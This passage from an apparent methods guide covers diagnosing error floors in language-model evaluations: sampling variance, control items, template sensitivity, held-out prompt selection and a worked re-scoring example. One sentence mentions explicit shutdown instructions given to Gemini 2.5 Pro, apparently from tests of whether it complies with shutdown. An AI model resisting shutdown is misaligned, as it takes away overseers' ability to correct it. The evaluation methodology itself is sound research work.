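Some of the changed items would have changed anyway, since sampled replies vary from run to run. These changes should be about equal in both directions, so McNemar's test allows for them, but the evaluator can't attribute every one of the 24 repairs to the new prompt. Running the old prompt twice shows how many items change when the wording stays the same. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that studies without such repeats can mistake this variation for an effect of the prompt. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests models as judges of software agents, changing the format of one judge's prompt moved its alignment score by more than 5 points, while changing the randomness of its sampling moved it by at most 0.6. The effect of format was different with a second combination of models, and on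 hard queries its direction depended on the combination.

A significant result therefore applies to the model and prompts tested, and may not carry over to others. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues give an extreme example in *State of What Art?*, from tasks such as writing a word without a certain letter. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in the instruction lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46.

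If changing the setup removes errors, the old setup contributed to them. If it doesn't, the evaluator has ruled out only that change. Changing one factor at a time could also miss two factors that matter only in combination. For example, a request for reasoning may do harm only because the output limit is short.

### Control items

A control item uses the same template, kind of text and answer format as the failed item, but leaves out part of the reasoning. If the model passes the controls, it can parse the question and the scorer can parse its answers, so the failure must come from the reasoning that the controls leave out.

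Nezhurina and colleagues used this method for their Alice in Wonderland puzzle. Alice has *N* brothers and *M* sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is *M* + 1, because Alice is also his sister. Most of the language models they tested in 2024 were right less than 40% of the time. GPT-4 averaged 48% across four versions with different small numbers, but it was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another.

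Three controls begin with the same sentence about Alice and change only the question:

| Question | Answer | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | *N* | Understand the family |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | *N* + *M* | Choose and do a sum |
| How many girls are there in total? | *M* + 1 | Count Alice as a girl and add her |

The third control is the most informative because it has the same answer as the original puzzle and needs the same sum. Models that had almost always failed the puzzle did well on all three controls, and the large differences between versions mostly disappeared. Nezhurina and colleagues also tried prompts that encouraged careful thinking and prompts that allowed only a number. Average accuracy changed, but the differences between versions remained.

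The three controls make the scorer, the answer format and simple arithmetic unlikely causes. They don't test whether a model can look at the family from the brother's position, or explain why one pair of numbers should be so much harder than another. All three are easier than the puzzle, so passing them shows only that a model has the separate skills. The researchers conclude that the models fail to recognise the same problem in its different versions. That fits the results, although they tested few versions and name this as a limitation.

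Control items should be new, because leaked items can hide a floor. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the puzzle became public, solved it almost every time but did badly on a nearly identical, unpublished version with both Alice and Bob. To see whether training on the puzzle could produce this pattern, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of it. The model's accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of the original, but it still failed the version with Alice and Bob.

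A control keeps as much of the original item's text and format as possible, while a capability probe may look quite different from the item.

### Evaluating over many templates

Testing two prompts can show that wording matters, but not how much it matters in general. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of formatting alone by changing only details such as colons, spaces, capital letters and numbering style. With ten random formats per task, the median difference between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and for LLaMA-2-13B the difference reached 76 points on one task. Their tool, FormatSpread, divides a fixed number of evaluations equally between searching for the best format and searching for the worst, and concentrates on the most promising candidates as results come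 in.

They also found that changing the format could reverse which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant by McNemar's test. Each result was sound for its own format but didn't show which model was better in general.

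These figures probably overstate the models' own sensitivity. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored the options by probability, one of the methods that Hua and colleagues later blamed for exaggerating sensitivity. Exact matching produced even larger differences, but it is also a rigid method.

Mizrahi and colleagues extended the test from formatting to wording, using about 5,000 paraphrased instructions across 39 tasks and 20 models. To keep the cost down, they tried each paraphrase on only 100 items. A sample that size is enough to find differences of 20 points but far too small to study a floor, since a model that made no errors on 100 items could still have a true error rate of 3%.

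PromptEval, the method of Polo and colleagues, reduces the cost by testing each template on only a few items and predicting the rest. It gives every template *i* an ease θᵢ and every item *j* a difficulty βⱼ, and assumes that the model answers correctly with probability

σ(θᵢ − βⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function. The procedure has three stages:

1. Choose which combinations to run. At each step, take one of the templates with the fewest runs so far and pair it with one of the least-used items that it hasn't yet met.
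2. Fit θ and β to the results. This is an ordinary logistic regression and takes seconds on a laptop.
3. Estimate each template's accuracy by adding its actual results to the predicted probabilities for the items it didn't meet, and dividing by the number of items.

More complex versions also use features of the template's text to estimate θ. On MMLU, the method estimated the spread of accuracy over 100 templates with about as many runs as it takes to test two templates in full. The median took fewer runs to estimate than the extremes.

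It is less suitable for floors. The formula treats a good template as helping on every item, so it can't represent a template that breaks only a few particular items. Like METR's curve, it has no lapse rate. Its estimates are also too imprecise for a 1% floor. In the experiment with 100 judging prompts, which used about 2% of the possible evaluations, the better version was off by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points on average. Running every item is still the only safe method for a floor that small.

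In *DOVE*, Habba, Arviv and colleagues chose 100 items from each of 78 datasets and varied the options' labels, separators and order, the instructions, and the number of worked examples. This gives more than 6,500 versions of each item, and they ran nearly all of them. Worked examples made the results steadier, but accuracy still varied by more than 20 points in every dataset they plotted.

With this many versions, an evaluator can look for items that a model fails under all of them. Habba and colleagues propose defining such items as inherently hard and say they mark the real limits of a model's abilities. The definition is reasonable, but the claim about limits goes too far, because many of the items come from MMLU and some will have wrong answer keys. The items a model always fails are therefore the ones to audit for wrong keys.

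Success under some versions of a multiple-choice item is also weak evidence that the model knows the answer, because a model that always chooses the first option will be right whenever the correct answer comes first.

Thousands of templates are rarely necessary. On ARC-Challenge, Hua and colleagues got nearly the same spread and rankings from 12 templates as from more than 100.

### Mean, best or worst template

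Which figure to report depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the best template for developers who will build one fixed prompt into a product, since they can choose a good one. For a company presenting a new model, they recommend the mean, which shows how well the model copes with different wordings. They also define a combined score for applications in which users see and write the prompts:

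best × (1 − (best − mean))

A model with a best accuracy of 99% and a mean of 90% scores 0.99 × 0.91, or 0.90.

Polo and colleagues prefer quantiles. They compare the 95% quantile to what an expert prompt writer could achieve, the median to typical performance, and the 5% quantile to what a user with no experience writing prompts might get.

When a model's error rate appears to have a floor, the result from the best template is the right figure for judging whether the model can do the task at all. If people will write their own prompts, the mean error rate across templates is a better forecast, provided that the templates resemble what they write. Where a failure would be dangerous, the low end of accuracy matters most. The single worst template is a poor measure of this because adding templates can only lower the minimum, and the worst one may be broken. In DOVE, OLMoE's accuracy on HellaSwag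 ranged from 1% to 99% across templates. The 1% is far below chance, so it probably reflects unreadable replies or mixed-up labels rather than what the model understood. The 5% quantile of accuracy is less affected by such errors.

### Choosing a prompt on one half of the items

When an evaluator tries many templates, the best one's measured error rate is usually lower than its true error rate. Suppose that 20 templates all have a true error rate of 4%, and that an evaluator tests each on 500 items. Each template should make 20 errors on average, but if their errors are independent, the best one will make only about 12 on average, by chance. The evaluator would measure an error rate of 2.4% and report that a better prompt had removed two fifths of the errors, when it had removed none. In practice the templates share the same hard items, so the false improvement is usually smaller.

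The remedy is to divide the items into two halves at random before trying any templates, choose a prompt on one half, and report its error rate on the other. Mizrahi and colleagues similarly advise developers to confirm their choice on a new set of items. Variants of the same item should stay in the same half, or the second half won't be a fresh test. The evaluator should also run the old prompt on the second half and compare the two prompts' results with McNemar's test.

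Choosing the template more carefully also helps. Habba and colleagues compared ways of choosing a template from limited data. Picking the one with the best observed score did worse than choosing each feature separately by its average score, such as the best label style and then the best separator. Each average draws on many templates, so luck affects it less.

If the improvement holds on the second half, the new prompt does reduce errors for that model. But it may do so by including a hint that ordinary users would not give, as with the explicit shutdown instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No statistical test can detect that, so someone has to read the new prompt and decide whether the question is still the same.

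### A worked example

In this invented example, a model makes 40 errors on 1,000 easy items, an error rate of 4.0% with a Wilson interval of 3.0% to 5.4%. The previous model made 41, so the evaluator suspects a floor.

A second scorer finds that 22 of the 40 replies are correct but have the answer in an unexpected place. The evaluator confirms this by reading them. That leaves 18 errors. An audit then removes eight of the 18 items, five because their answer keys are wrong and three because the question leaves out a number. The model now has 10 errors on 992 items.

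| Stage | Errors | Items | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 40 | 1,000 | 4.0% |
| After re-scoring | 18 | 1,000 | 1.8% |
| After the item audit | 10 | 992 | 1.0% |

The interval for the last figure is 0.55% to 1.85%. Three quarters of the original errors were artifacts, and the model's true error rate appears to be about 1%.

So far the evaluator has checked only failures, so every correction has lowered the error rate. Suppose the evaluator also reads a random 200 of the 982 passes and finds two that were wrongly marked correct. If 1% of all the passes are false, there are about ten more errors, and the error rate is 2.0% instead of 1.0%.

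Two in 200 is a rough estimate, with an interval of 0.3% to 3.6%. The number of false passes could be from 3 to 35, which puts the total error rate between 1.3% and 4.5%, even if the count of ten confirmed errors is exact. The upper end is higher than the score the evaluator started with. Even if all 200 passes had been correct, there could still be about 15 false ones among the 982. Reading more passes would reduce the uncertainty far more than further work on the ten failures.

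The ten failures are also too few for much experimenting. If a new prompt fixes seven of them and breaks one other item, McNemar's test gives a *P* value of 0.07. The evaluator would need more easy items to find out whether the new prompt helps.

### Matching patterns to causes

Few of these patterns are conclusive alone, so the last column gives the check that would best confirm or rule out the likely cause.

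| Pattern | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The score is below chance, or many replies are unreadable | Scorer or answer format | Read replies and re-score them |
| Replies stop before a final answer | Output limit | Run the same items with a higher limit |
| Several models give the same answer, and it differs from the key | Wrong key, or a mistake the models share | Have an expert answer without seeing the key |
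| Different items fail on each run | Random lapses or harness faults | Read the logs, then allow more reasoning |
| The same items fail on every run but pass with another template | Wording or format that this model handles badly | Compare the templates on new items |
| The same items fail under every template | Faulty items or a real weakness | Audit the items, then add controls |
| One of several near-identical items fails in many models | A fault or an unusual difficulty in that item | Read it beside the versions that pass |
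| The model passes the controls but fails the original items | The reasoning that the controls leave out | Write new items that need the same reasoning |
| Errors increase steadily with the length of the task | Mistakes that build up over many steps | Test shorter tasks and other procedures |
| A better prompt loses its advantage on the second half of the items | Luck in choosing the prompt | Choose again with more items |
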